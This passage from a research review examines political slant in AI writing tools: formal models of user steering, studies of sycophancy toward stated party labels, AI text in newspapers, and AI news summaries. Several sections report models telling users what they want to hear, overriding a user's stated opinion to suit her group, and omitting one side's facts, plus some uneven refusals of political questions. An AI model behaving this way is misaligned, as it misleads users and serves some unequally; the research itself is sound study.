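Letting users opt out changes the mix of users who remain. If Γ = 1 and the model leans by 0.5, about 17% of all users opt out on the marchers' side and fewer than 3% on the police side. The journalist at −1 leaves because her loss of 1.01 from using the model is just above the loss of 1 from writing alone. Her articles then express her view exactly. But the remaining users lean in the model's direction, so a company that compared the model's output with its current users' preferences would underestimate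 the lean. This is a good reason to include former users in the reference population.

### Preferences with more than one dimension

A single left–right scale leaves out most of what a journalist cares about. She may want a sympathetic account of the marchers, a short article and a restrained headline, but specify only the first. Castro and colleagues expect their main results to hold with several dimensions, because the same trade-off applies to each. They leave open how correlations between preferences would change the outcome.

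Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, provide a formal model with such correlations. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite typical tastes. Each of her preferences differs from her group's typical one with probability p. The AI model can ask about k preferences before it guesses the rest, and the user's utility is

U = n − k − B

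where B is the number of wrong guesses. Answering a question therefore costs as much as a correct guess is worth.

Suppose there are ten preferences, 80% of users belong to the larger group, and p = 0.1. If the AI model asks nothing, it does best to give everyone what the larger group typically wants. Members of that group then have an expected utility of 9, and members of the smaller group have 1. If the model asks one question and uses the answer to guess the user's group, both groups have an expected utility of about 7.4. This removes the inequality between the groups and leaves the average over all users almost unchanged.

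In this case, the model can infer many of a user's preferences from one clue, so users in a minority do not necessarily have to make many separate corrections. But 10% of the users in each group differ from their group on the preference that the question is about. The model assigns them to the wrong group, and their expected utility is 0.9. When preferences are correlated, the people who lose most may be those with unusual combinations of views, even if each view is common, such as a journalist who sympathises with the marchers but wants harsher sentences for those who broke windows.

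In both formal models, an AI model favours common preferences when users say little about what they want. Park and colleagues add that outputs become alike on the preferences users leave unspecified. A journalist could correct the slant of her article and still end up with the same structure, headline style and sources as everyone else.

The claim that most users are content with the default depends on most of them having views near the middle. That is true of a bell curve, but opinion on some political issues has two peaks. If half of the journalists were near −2 and half near +2, a default at 0 would be exactly at the average but suit almost nobody, and far fewer users would accept it than the 61% in the example.

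### Users who do not notice the lean

Castro and colleagues assume that users know the model's distribution and can predict how large their errors will be. They make this assumption to show that the problems arise even when users understand the model perfectly, and they consider it more realistic for experienced users. Kellogg Insight points out that in ordinary use, people may not notice a small bias.

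In the example, knowing about the model's bias halves its effect on published texts, although it doesn't help centrists, who accept the draft either way. Suppose the model leans by 0.5 but every user believes it is unbiased, steers it accordingly, and doesn't notice the difference in the draft. The average text then moves by about 0.38, three-quarters of the lean, compared with 0.19 when users know about the bias. The journalist at −1 publishes at −0.25 on average instead of −0.57, and her loss is 1.16 instead of 1.01.

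Real users probably fall between these extremes, and one side may be more aware of a lean than the other. In the experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Republicans saw a stronger left-leaning slant in the models' answers than Democrats did. If the users whom a lean disadvantages are also the most likely to notice it, more of them will correct it than if both sides were equally aware. But it is easier to notice a slant in someone else's comparison of two answers than in a draft that is otherwise good enough to publish.

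Experience with AI may not help much either. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that participants with more AI experience tended to stay closer to the AI's suggestions. Experienced users may know that a draft is not quite what they want but decide it is good enough, which would fit the formal model. They may also trust the AI more. The study could not rule out that they had another goal it did not measure.

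The same study gives reason to doubt that every kind of steering should be treated alike. In one of its two experiments, participants offered a reward for originality put barely more effort into using the AI than the comparison group but submitted much more diverse texts. Much of the added diversity came from their own edits. The formal model treats an edit only as information for the AI, which then produces the final text. In practice, edits change the text directly, so a user who is sure of one sentence can make it exactly as she wants. The formal model may therefore overstate how much of the default survives in a carefully edited article, though the participants were trying to be original rather than to express a view they already held.

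### Tastes that change

The formal model also assumes that the user's preference stays the same while she works. If the draft makes the word "riot" seem more natural to her, she will feel she has lost less, and researchers who ask for her preference afterwards will measure a smaller fidelity error. But her article will be no closer to the one she would originally have written, so a study of this loss needs to record people's preferences before they see a draft. Castro and colleagues suggest that changes in taste could make homogenization worse. Whether writing with a slanted model changes people's opinions is a separate empirical question.

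### Unequal steering costs

In the worked example, λ is 1 for everyone, so the user at 2 loses more than the user at 0.5 only because her views are further from the default. The difference grows quickly if steering is also harder for her. Doubling λ for the user at 2 raises her loss from 1.12 to 1.77, an increase of 0.64, while the lean of 0.5 adds only 0.09 to the loss of the user at −2. Doubling λ for the user at 0.5 does not change her loss, because she already accepts the default. For people with unusual views, how easily they can correct a model can therefore matter far more than where its default lies.

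*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that such inequality is likely but does not measure how large it is. Users outside the default have to correct more outputs and work harder to make their preferences clear. They may also have to give up more privacy. A journalist with mainstream views can get a suitable draft without revealing her politics, but one with unpopular views has to state them. The information measure in Castro's model assigns both journalists the same burden for an equally precise signal, so it doesn't capture the additional risk of revealing an unpopular view.

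The best experimental evidence concerns culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote short texts in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of them, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with the tab key, reject or ignore.

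The model's suggestions made both groups more productive, but the Americans gained more. The Indian participants also began to write more like the Americans, both in what they described and in how they described it. They wrote about their own food and festivals more as a Western outsider might.

These results support the prediction that people further from a model's default benefit less from it, but they don't show that each correction took more effort for Indian participants. Even with the same λ for everyone, users who start further away have to steer more or accept a larger error. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people at different distances from the default to make equally large corrections and compare how long they took. The setting also made steering difficult for everyone, because participants could not give the model instructions and could only correct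 it by refusing a suggestion and typing.

Making a model easier to steer should reduce the pull towards common tastes, and one experiment on AI agents fits this prediction. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), an agent chose for a user between pairs of pages, both of which the user had already shown they liked. The researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. A generic agent's choices were less distinctive than the random picks by 0.21 standard deviations. For an agent with information about the user's preferences, the difference was 0.08. Both effects are small, but both agents favoured the more popular pages.

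The personalized agent learned about its users without asking them to explain themselves, which is close to lowering λ. It reduced the pull by more than half but did not remove it. Castro and colleagues simulate what happens over several generations of models if unusual users can steer more easily, but they leave a full treatment of unequal steering effort to future work. Their single-period results imply that improving steering most helps the people who already steer. A better way to give instructions would help the journalist at 2 immediately, while the one at 0.5 would keep accepting the draft until steering became easy enough for her to start.

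## Does the gap close when users say who they are or what they want?

Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that telling a model which group to answer for helped only a little. They tried to steer models towards 22 groups, such as Republicans, on 500 contentious poll questions. The prompt gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to answer like a member of the group. For each question they counted only the method that worked best, which makes the models look better. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group's views, but they usually improved by a similar factor for every group, so the differences between well and poorly represented groups remained.

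Newer models shift their answers much further, sometimes to the other side of an issue. How far they shift depends on what the user reveals, and some models react more to a user's political label than to the opinion the user states.

### Cues that users give without meaning to

Demographic details have the weakest effect. *Framing the Narrative* put invented user biographies before survey questions and varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Only ideology mattered much; the other four had small and inconsistent effects, so an older user can't count on getting answers closer to those of older people by mentioning her age.

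Vocabulary has a larger effect. In the same study, ten models answered pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, in the direction of the side that uses the term. Changing the term reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for three closed ones, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Changing the premise had an even larger effect, 1.14 points. For instance, one version of a question about immigration might open with pressure on public services and the other with economic growth. Some of that difference may come from models agreeing with the premise rather than changing their position on the policy.

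A journalist who writes "riot" in her request therefore steers the draft without extra effort. This helps her only if her vocabulary matches her politics. A conservative who writes "undocumented migrants" pulls the draft away from her own view.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that the company's models stay close to objective when a prompt is neutral or slightly slanted, but show moderate bias when it is emotionally charged. In some of the biased answers, the model escalated the user's charged language.

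### Naming a party

Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions fixed and changed only who seemed to be asking. In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of questions:

- the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire
- 25 questions from a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types
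- 1,540 Pew poll questions, for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered

They then repeated the first two sets and the 500 most partisan poll questions with different opening sentences, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

When the prompt had no opening sentence, all six models leaned left on all three sets. The table shows how often their answers to the 500 partisan questions were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

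| Who is asking | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six models were then closer to Republicans on most questions. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved furthest, to 14–15%. On the Political Compass Test, five models moved to the right of centre, while GPT-4o stayed on the left.

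Törnberg and Schimmel also measured how far the answers moved, using the Wasserstein distance. The conservative sentence brought them 0.081 closer to Republicans and the progressive one brought them 0.010 closer to Democrats, a ratio of about eight to one. The ratio is unstable because the smaller shift is close to zero. Another statistical analysis of the same data gives thirteen to one, and across four runs the progressive sentence produced no average movement towards Democrats. The Wasserstein distance can also miss movement to the left, because a model that goes past the typical Democrat gets further from Democrats again. Measured by share of questions, the progressive sentence moved the models by 10 to 17 points, so the ratio is nearer three to one. The models clearly move further for a conservative, but how much further is uncertain.

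### Does the default lean come from a guess about the user?

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what it infers the user wants to hear. On their account, a model that receives a bare list of political questions infers that a researcher is testing it and gives answers a researcher would like.

To check this, the researchers took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the models had no information about the asker, they chose the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one typical of Republicans 11% of the time. They chose the Democratic answer 87% of the time when the asker was a progressive Democrat and 19% of the time when the asker was a conservative Republican. The researchers also had the models describe the likely asker, and 94% of the descriptions mentioned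 a researcher, pollster or someone similar, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that a model that already gives mostly left-leaning answers has little room to move left and a lot of room to move right. Consistent with this, the models that leaned furthest left by default moved the most to the right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80) and the least to the left for the progressive.

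Törnberg and Schimmel take the first correlation as evidence against a fixed ideology, because a model with fixed left-wing views should change its answers little for a conservative user. But the same correlation would appear in any set of models that end up giving similar conservative answers, since those that start further left must shift more to reach them. It would also appear if models treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. They accept that this probably explains part of the effect.

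Some of their other results suggest that the lean depends little on an academic audience. They introduced the asker as an ordinary American, a student doing homework for a civics class, or a retiree who got a survey in the mail. On the 30 most partisan questions, none of these moved the answers more than 0.035 away from Democrats, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If models leaned left mainly to please a researcher, the retiree should have made a bigger difference. The models also placed the presumed asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), near the middle. When the models named the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted, they may have been treating their own answer as the one anybody would want.

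The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model's politics change with the user's stated party, but weaker evidence about where its left-leaning default comes from. The source of the default matters less to users than to researchers, because someone who gives no sign of being conservative gets left-leaning answers under either explanation. Because the experiment used isolated questions, it can't show whether the shift fades or grows over a long conversation.

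### When the label and the opinion disagree

A party label is a crude description of what someone thinks. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested labels and opinions separately. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items about policy, each with evidence for both sides. Some prompts described the user as one of nine political types defined by Pew, such as "Committed Conservatives". Others contained only a first-person opinion, and some contained both. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored each response from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

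The table gives the difference between the effects of right-leaning and left-leaning cues for three of the models. A negative number means the model moved away from the user's side.

| Model | Political type only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across all 13 models, those that reacted most to the label tended to react least to the opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). A user who wants to steer a model can't easily tell which kind she is using. Giving both cues doesn't help much, because together they usually shifted the output about as much as the stronger cue did alone.

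The two cues can also conflict. When a Committed Conservative gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. In effect, they wrote for the typical member of her group and overrode what she had said. The three judges agreed less on responses to combined cues, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but scoring noise is unlikely to explain a shift of nearly seven points in the wrong direction.

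In one form of caricature, a model replaces a varied group with its most typical member. Santurkar and colleagues described an early case, in which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. This matched the most common view among liberals but left out the liberals who disagreed. When a model does this in a draft, users who disagree with most of their group get a worse text because they named their group.

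Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure can't detect whether a model reproduces the disagreement within a party. A model that always gives the most common Republican answer will be closer to Republicans than to Democrats on nearly every partisan question, even though many Republicans would answer differently.

Six of the 13 models also moved less far to the right for Pew's "Faith and Flag Conservatives" than for Committed Conservatives, although the Faith and Flag group is further right. Fu and colleagues read some of these responses and found that the models had begun to analyse the group instead of writing from its point of view.

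### Longer conversations

Users who keep arguing with a model can make it more receptive to their views, but a large difference between political groups can remain. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had simulated users debate the Political Compass statements with four open models over five turns. They recorded how often a model accepted the user's argument or built on it. Between the first turn and the last, this rate rose from 48% to 82% for left-wing users and from 9% to 19% for radical right-wing users.

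The left-wing users had an advantage in this test because they often defended a position that the model already supported. The researchers therefore ran another version in which they assigned the positions, so a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it because the state is overreaching. When everyone defended the conservative position, the models accepted the left-wing users' arguments 37% of the time by the last turn and the radical right-wing users' arguments 11% of the time. This shows that the models were reacting to the kind of reasoning as well as the conclusion.

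These results are compatible with the large shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found for conservatives, because the two studies measured different things. A model can move a long way towards a conservative user and still accept fewer of her arguments, because it started further from her. The users also showed their politics through their arguments, a less direct cue than a stated party.

The simulated users had instructions to keep pressing their point, which real people do less consistently. When Elbouanani and colleagues replayed real arguments from the website Debate.org, the models accepted fewer of them overall, but they still accepted a larger share from left-wing users (39% at the end of the debates) than from right-wing users (16%).

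### Memory and personalization

A chatbot that draws on earlier conversations could adapt to a user's politics without any effort from her. The best test so far, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), used real conversations from 38 American college students, who sent a chatbot 90 messages on average over two weeks. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote short explanations of policies on ten political topics, once with the student's conversation history and once without. The students rated on a four-point scale how close each text was to their own views.

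On average, the history made no significant difference. The texts came about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to a student's views, but only when the model could infer those views. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's description of their politics at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%. Both models declined to guess a student's politics far more often than personality, probably because two weeks of questions about coursework and recipes contain few political clues.

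Many products store a condensed profile of the user instead of a full history. Jain and colleagues tested such profiles only on requests for personal advice, using stories in which the user had behaved badly. With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45 percentage points more likely to find no fault with the user, and Claude Sonnet 4 was 33 points more likely, but GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly. Profiles might have a similar effect on political texts, especially if they record a user's party, but this experiment didn't test that.

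### Asking for neutrality or for one side

Users can also say what kind of text they want instead of describing themselves. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to take a neutral stance. According to Harrison, participants found the resulting answers less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more. The answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often. Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced the perceived left-leaning slant most among Republicans.

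Developers can give this instruction on the user's behalf. Anthropic includes guidance on political even-handedness in Claude's standing instructions and reports that the guidance can make a substantial difference, although Claude doesn't always follow it.

A neutral draft suits a journalist in the middle of the scale but not one at −2 or +2, so the instruction to be neutral can replace a bias toward one side with one that narrows the range of views. Hall also warns that neutrality can favour the status quo, and that some facts and principles should outweigh users' impressions of slant.

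The most reliable way to change which side a draft takes is to tell the model which side to argue. In the Swedish election study, Bruinsma and colleagues told models to write that a proposal was a good idea or a bad one. Depending on the model, 83 to 93% of the texts requested in favor supported the proposal, and 97 to 99% of those requested against it opposed it. No model had written mostly against any proposal when the prompt was neutral, so a model's default output is a poor guide to what it will write on request.

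These figures show that models take the side they are asked to take, but not that the resulting article matches the user's views. A mildly sceptical text and a furious one both count as opposing the proposal. The instruction also leaves the choice of arguments to the model. A socialist and a nationalist who both oppose the euro would want different essays, but either could give the instruction "argue that the euro is a bad idea".

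### Who is left with the default

Steering can only help the users who do it, and nobody seems to have a good count of them. Some users do steer, because the annotators who built IssueBench had to remove words that implied a side from real writing requests, but this doesn't show what share of users do. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but that total includes answers about code and cooking. If one request in a hundred were political, up to 1% of political answers could be biased. The estimate also doesn't measure how many users had stated a view.

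Some users don't mention their politics because they don't know that the model has a political leaning. Others have no reason to, such as someone who wants a quick summary of a new law. The results for the retiree and the ordinary American suggest that users who leave out their politics get output close to the default, whatever their views.

Users with mixed views can't convey them with a party label. The journalist who sympathises with the marchers but wants harsher sentences for those who broke windows may get a draft that is lenient on sentencing if she calls herself a progressive, and may lose the sympathetic account of the march if she calls herself a conservative. She has to state her view on each issue, which takes more effort, and the results for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B suggest that she should leave out the label when she does.

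Models can also fail to answer when a user states a view. In *Framing the Narrative*, Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9% of the survey questions that came with a user biography. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable answer to only 59% even after repeated attempts, and it failed more often when the biography was conservative. These were multiple-choice questions about political opinions, which models may be more likely to refuse than requests for an article. Still, a conservative who states their views to correct a left-leaning default may get no answer.

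### The cost of a close match

If steering worked perfectly, every user would get text that fits her views. Hall asks whether it is good for people to choose an AI that shares their values if it then tells them only what they already believe. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that this is already a risk on social media. Replies written with a model tend to adopt the position of the post they answer, whether liberal or conservative, so they reinforce the shared view among people who already agree.

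Fu and colleagues found that 9% of responses left out one side's facts or arguments when the model had no information about the user. This rose to 28% when the user gave an opinion and to 20% when the prompt contained only her political type. She may find the omissions harder to notice in the last case, because she never asked the model to take a side and the responses looked more balanced.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants the text for. A columnist who has read both sides and wants help with her argument loses little if the draft omits the opposing side. A reporter who asks what happened at a demonstration needs both the police's account and the marchers', and a model that adapts to her sympathies may leave one of them out. *Framing the Narrative* did not compare this kind of adaptation with social media and other personalized sources, so it doesn't show that chatbots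 narrow anyone's view of politics more than those sources do.

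## Who is most affected in news and political writing?

The formal model of Castro and colleagues predicts that more users will accept a generative model's default output when steering it takes more effort. In the worked example, doubling that effort raises the share who accept the default from 61% to 68%. Breaking news makes steering harder, so more of the default should reach print. The formal model also predicts that texts will change most for writers whose views are moderately far from the generative model's centre.

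The studies below measure how much published text comes from models, who uses the models, and how AI summaries and rewrites differ from the originals. None tests the prediction about moderately off-centre writers, because none has the articles those writers would have written without a model. Any claim about which writers lose most is therefore an inference from these results.

### AI-written text in newspapers

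*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check 186,507 articles published on the websites of 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of AI and human writing.

| Articles, June to September 2025 | Share flagged |
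|---|---|
| Papers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller papers | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| News in the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal | 0.71% |
| Opinion in the same three papers | 4.56% |

Readers of small papers see far more AI text than readers of national ones. About 80% of the flagged articles in languages other than English were in Spanish, so people who read American news in Spanish are among the most exposed. Machine translation doesn't seem to be the main reason, since machine-translating 300 English articles usually made Pangram less likely to flag them.

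In news reporting, models are used more for topics where slant matters little. Pangram's scores averaged 27.7% for weather, 5.2% for crime and justice, and 4.3% for war and conflict. People still write almost all crime and justice stories, the category that includes reports of arrests at a demonstration.

Two of Pangram's makers co-wrote the study, but false alarms seem too rare to explain these figures. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out. GPTZero, a rival detector, gave the same label to 78% of 500 articles that Pangram had marked as AI-generated.

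A more serious limitation is that a detector responds to wording. It will miss a reporter who rewrites every sentence of a model's draft but keeps its order and choice of sources, and it may flag a reporter who only used a model to polish her own argument. The 9.1% figure therefore does not measure the share of articles that carry a model's slant.

Readers can rarely correct for a slant, because they don't know which articles were written with AI. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only seven authors disclosed that they had used AI, and 186 of the papers had no public AI policy. In a Pew Research Center survey, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI had made something, but only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could.

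The project's website, AI News Audit (2025), has since added articles published up to June 2026, but the announcement gives no new overall share. Newspapers contained much less AI text in 2025 than the wider web. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis of 55,400 English-language pages, in which about half of new articles since early 2025 have been mainly AI-generated.

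### How a correct article can take a side

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) describes framing as the selection, emphasis and organisation of content in ways that construct meaning. Suppose that every statement in this table is true of the demonstration:

| Choice | Draft closer to the police | Draft closer to the marchers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening fact | Police arrested forty people | Three thousand people marched against rent rises |
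| First person quoted | A shopkeeper with a broken window | An organiser |
| Cause of the damage | Marchers ignored an order to leave | Police closed the agreed route |

A fact-checker would pass both drafts. The choice of cause probably matters most, because it affects whom readers blame. In a similar example from Bruinsma and colleagues, a text in favour of harsher sentences can emphasise victims, public order, state authority or inequality.

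These choices also differ in how easy they are to correct. The journalist can change "riot" to "protest" in seconds and move the organisers up from the ninth paragraph in a few minutes. But if the draft leaves out the closed route, she has to know about it already or find out herself, which is the work she hoped to avoid. A headline has room for only one of these facts, so a model's default has more influence per word there than anywhere else in the article.

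### Reporters

Journalists use AI more for supporting tasks than for writing stories. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* surveyed 1,004 journalists in late 2024. At least once a month, 49% used AI for transcription or captions, 22% for story research, 16% for parts of articles such as headlines, and 10% for first drafts.

Use has probably grown since then. In a 2026 survey by Cision, a company that sells public relations software, 21% of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets said they didn't use AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*). The most common uses were again preparatory, such as brainstorming angles and interview questions (48%) and research and fact-checking (43%).

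Slant can also enter during research. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The AI tools these professionals used for research influenced which sources and perspectives they came across before writing. The interviewees worried that personalized news would narrow what audiences see, but mostly treated gaps in their own research tools as technical faults that a better prompt or model would fix.

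An editor who checks the finished article can't see which sources the reporter never found. In the UK survey, 44% of journalists said their outlet had guidelines on human oversight of AI, but only 27% said it had any on bias. Sixteen interviews can show that such omissions are a risk, but not how often they change a story.

The evidence for the prediction about deadlines is weak. In the UK, 43% of business journalists used AI at least weekly, compared with 21% of lifestyle journalists. The Reuters Institute suggests that this is because much business reporting is time-sensitive and full of data. Either the time pressure or the data could explain the difference, and a reporter who uses AI often may still correct everything it writes.

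Newsrooms routinely rewrite other outlets' stories, and a model can do this in seconds. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, Johansen and Baumann (2025) simulated this with 104,761 Danish articles from 2022. They replaced 10, 25 or 50% of the articles with AI rewrites and measured how similar the coverage of each topic became.

The effect depended on how varied the coverage was to begin with. Danish outlets share a lot of copy from one news agency, and rewriting single articles with AI made their coverage more varied. When the researchers removed the articles based on agency copy, the same kind of rewriting made the rest more alike. AI rewriting therefore seems to reduce variety where reporters had been producing it themselves.

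More varied text can still leave out information. When DeepSeek-V3.2 adapted the same source articles as human journalists, it left out named entities, such as people and organisations, at more than twice the human rate. Telling the model to preserve sources and figures cut the gain in variety to about a quarter of that under the standard instructions. A newsroom may therefore have to choose between keeping the facts in its source articles and differing from its competitors' copy.

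Reporters at small papers are probably the most affected. Their papers publish the most AI text, and shrinking newsrooms leave fewer people to correct it. At Cleveland's Plain Dealer, which uses AI to draft articles, an applicant withdrew from a fellowship after learning that the job involved using an AI writing tool instead of writing. But nobody has measured how much these drafts differ from what local reporters would have written.

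### Opinion writers

Most of the AI text on the opinion pages of the three national papers comes from guest writers. Russell and colleagues found that politicians, executives and scientists used AI the most, while Pangram flagged fewer than 0.5% of veteran columnists' pieces.

More recently, Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, used Pangram to check 310 guest columns that the same papers published over about a month in summer 2026. Pangram labelled 10 as AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written, or 16% in total. This share can't be compared directly with the 4.56% from 2025, which includes staff columnists.

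Guest writers usually know what they want to argue, so they can easily steer a model's position and leave the prose to the model. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller used AI to write a Wall Street Journal column criticising Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interventions in the bond market. The AI-text detector Pangram gave the column a score of 100%, but a model is unlikely to criticise Bessent by default, so Druckenmiller seems to have kept his own argument while giving up his style. The Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the column on similar grounds, saying that what matters is whether a piece reflects its author's original argument.

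A column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, also scored 100%, but it is harder to tell whether ChatGPT changed the argument. Schnell said that the column came from his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. A model could easily change the view an argument expresses while refining it, but Pangram can't detect whether this happened. Schnell, who comes from Venezuela, also pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

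Rules against AI text don't keep it out of opinion pages. The New York Times bans guest writers from drafting essays with AI, and the Washington Post makes them confirm they didn't use it, but the AI detector Pangram flagged columns in both papers.

Local opinion writers may lose more of their own style than writers at major outlets when they use AI. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) analysed about 600 passages from opinion articles. On its vocabulary index, human-written passages scored 55.1 in local outlets and 66.8 in major ones, a gap of 11.7 points. AI-written passages scored 75.1 and 77.1, a gap of only 2.0. However, the researchers chose the passages that a detector classified most confidently, which favours typical AI prose and could make AI writing look more uniform than it is.

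### Campaigners and citizens who write to persuade

A campaigner wants a text that takes her side, so a model can fail her by supporting it only partly. In the tests by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini often took the side the prompt asked for but added points for the other side. It usually did this on 77 of the 212 issues when the prompt called for a positive text, and on 86 when it called for a negative one. Such additions are a fidelity error in a campaign leaflet, though they might improve a news report.

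This affects some campaigners more than others. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote entirely in favour of something by default, the less often it wrote entirely against it on request (correlation −0.65). The model wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language by default, so a campaigner against it would be more likely to get a hedged text than a campaigner for it. The newer models in the Swedish election study nearly always took the requested side, but that study also counted hedged texts as successes.

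Right-leaning writers may have a further disadvantage. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had nine models summarise 1,000 news articles in about 100 tokens each, instructing them to write from the left, the centre or the right. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary. The table shows how often the label matched the instruction for the five commercial models.

| Model | Left-leaning summary requested | Right-leaning summary requested |
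|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |

Most of the failures were summaries that Gemini labelled as centrist. A conservative who asks for a right-leaning text would therefore often get a neutral one, while a progressive would more often get what she asked for. But Gemini was the only judge. In another part of the study, it labelled too many human-written articles as centrist, and it may also recognise left-leaning framing more easily than right-leaning framing.

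A model can also refuse a request, and whether it does may depend on the type of text. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a model may write a policy memo on an issue but refuse to write a persuasive social media post about it. This would disadvantage a volunteer who needs a post compared with an adviser who needs a memo, even if both hold the same view.

They didn't measure whether refusals differ in this way. The models in their study refused 0.9% of all requests, from 0.1% for Mistral to 2.9% for DeepSeek. A low total doesn't rule out a high rate for one kind of text. Each of the 77 writing templates produced about 1.3% of the texts, so the models could have refused two-thirds of the requests based on one template, and none of the others, and still reached 0.9%.

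Refusals depend on which side the user wants to take. In the IssueBench tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused most requests for a positive text on 24 issues, but refused most requests for a negative text on only four. The list includes 25 issues such as white supremacy and domestic violence, which probably account for many of the refused positive texts. Few people would object to those refusals.

### Readers

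Most people don't yet get news from chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents worldwide used them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% called AI their main source of news. Press Gazette reports that use is not rising in the UK or the US.

Use is highest in the youngest age group, at 17%, compared with 5% in the oldest. It is also higher among people who are very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%). A slant in either direction therefore reaches many readers who disagree with it.

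People who get news from chatbots often don't see the original article. Across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and somewhat less than half of them (4% of people) always or often clicked through to the source. In Sweden, many young and first-time voters have adopted chatbots, and Bruinsma and colleagues note that these voters are more likely than others to switch parties between elections. A slanted answer could matter more to them than to committed voters, but Bruinsma and colleagues only analysed texts and did not test any effect on votes.

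The largest comparison of AI summaries with the original news found that summaries can reduce political slant. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had the browsers Chrome, Edge and Comet each summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets for *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. On average, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, while 94.7% of neutral articles got a neutral one.

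The results were less even for articles that favoured or criticised a party:

| Stance of the original article | Number of articles | Share with a more neutral summary |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Against Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| For Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Against Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

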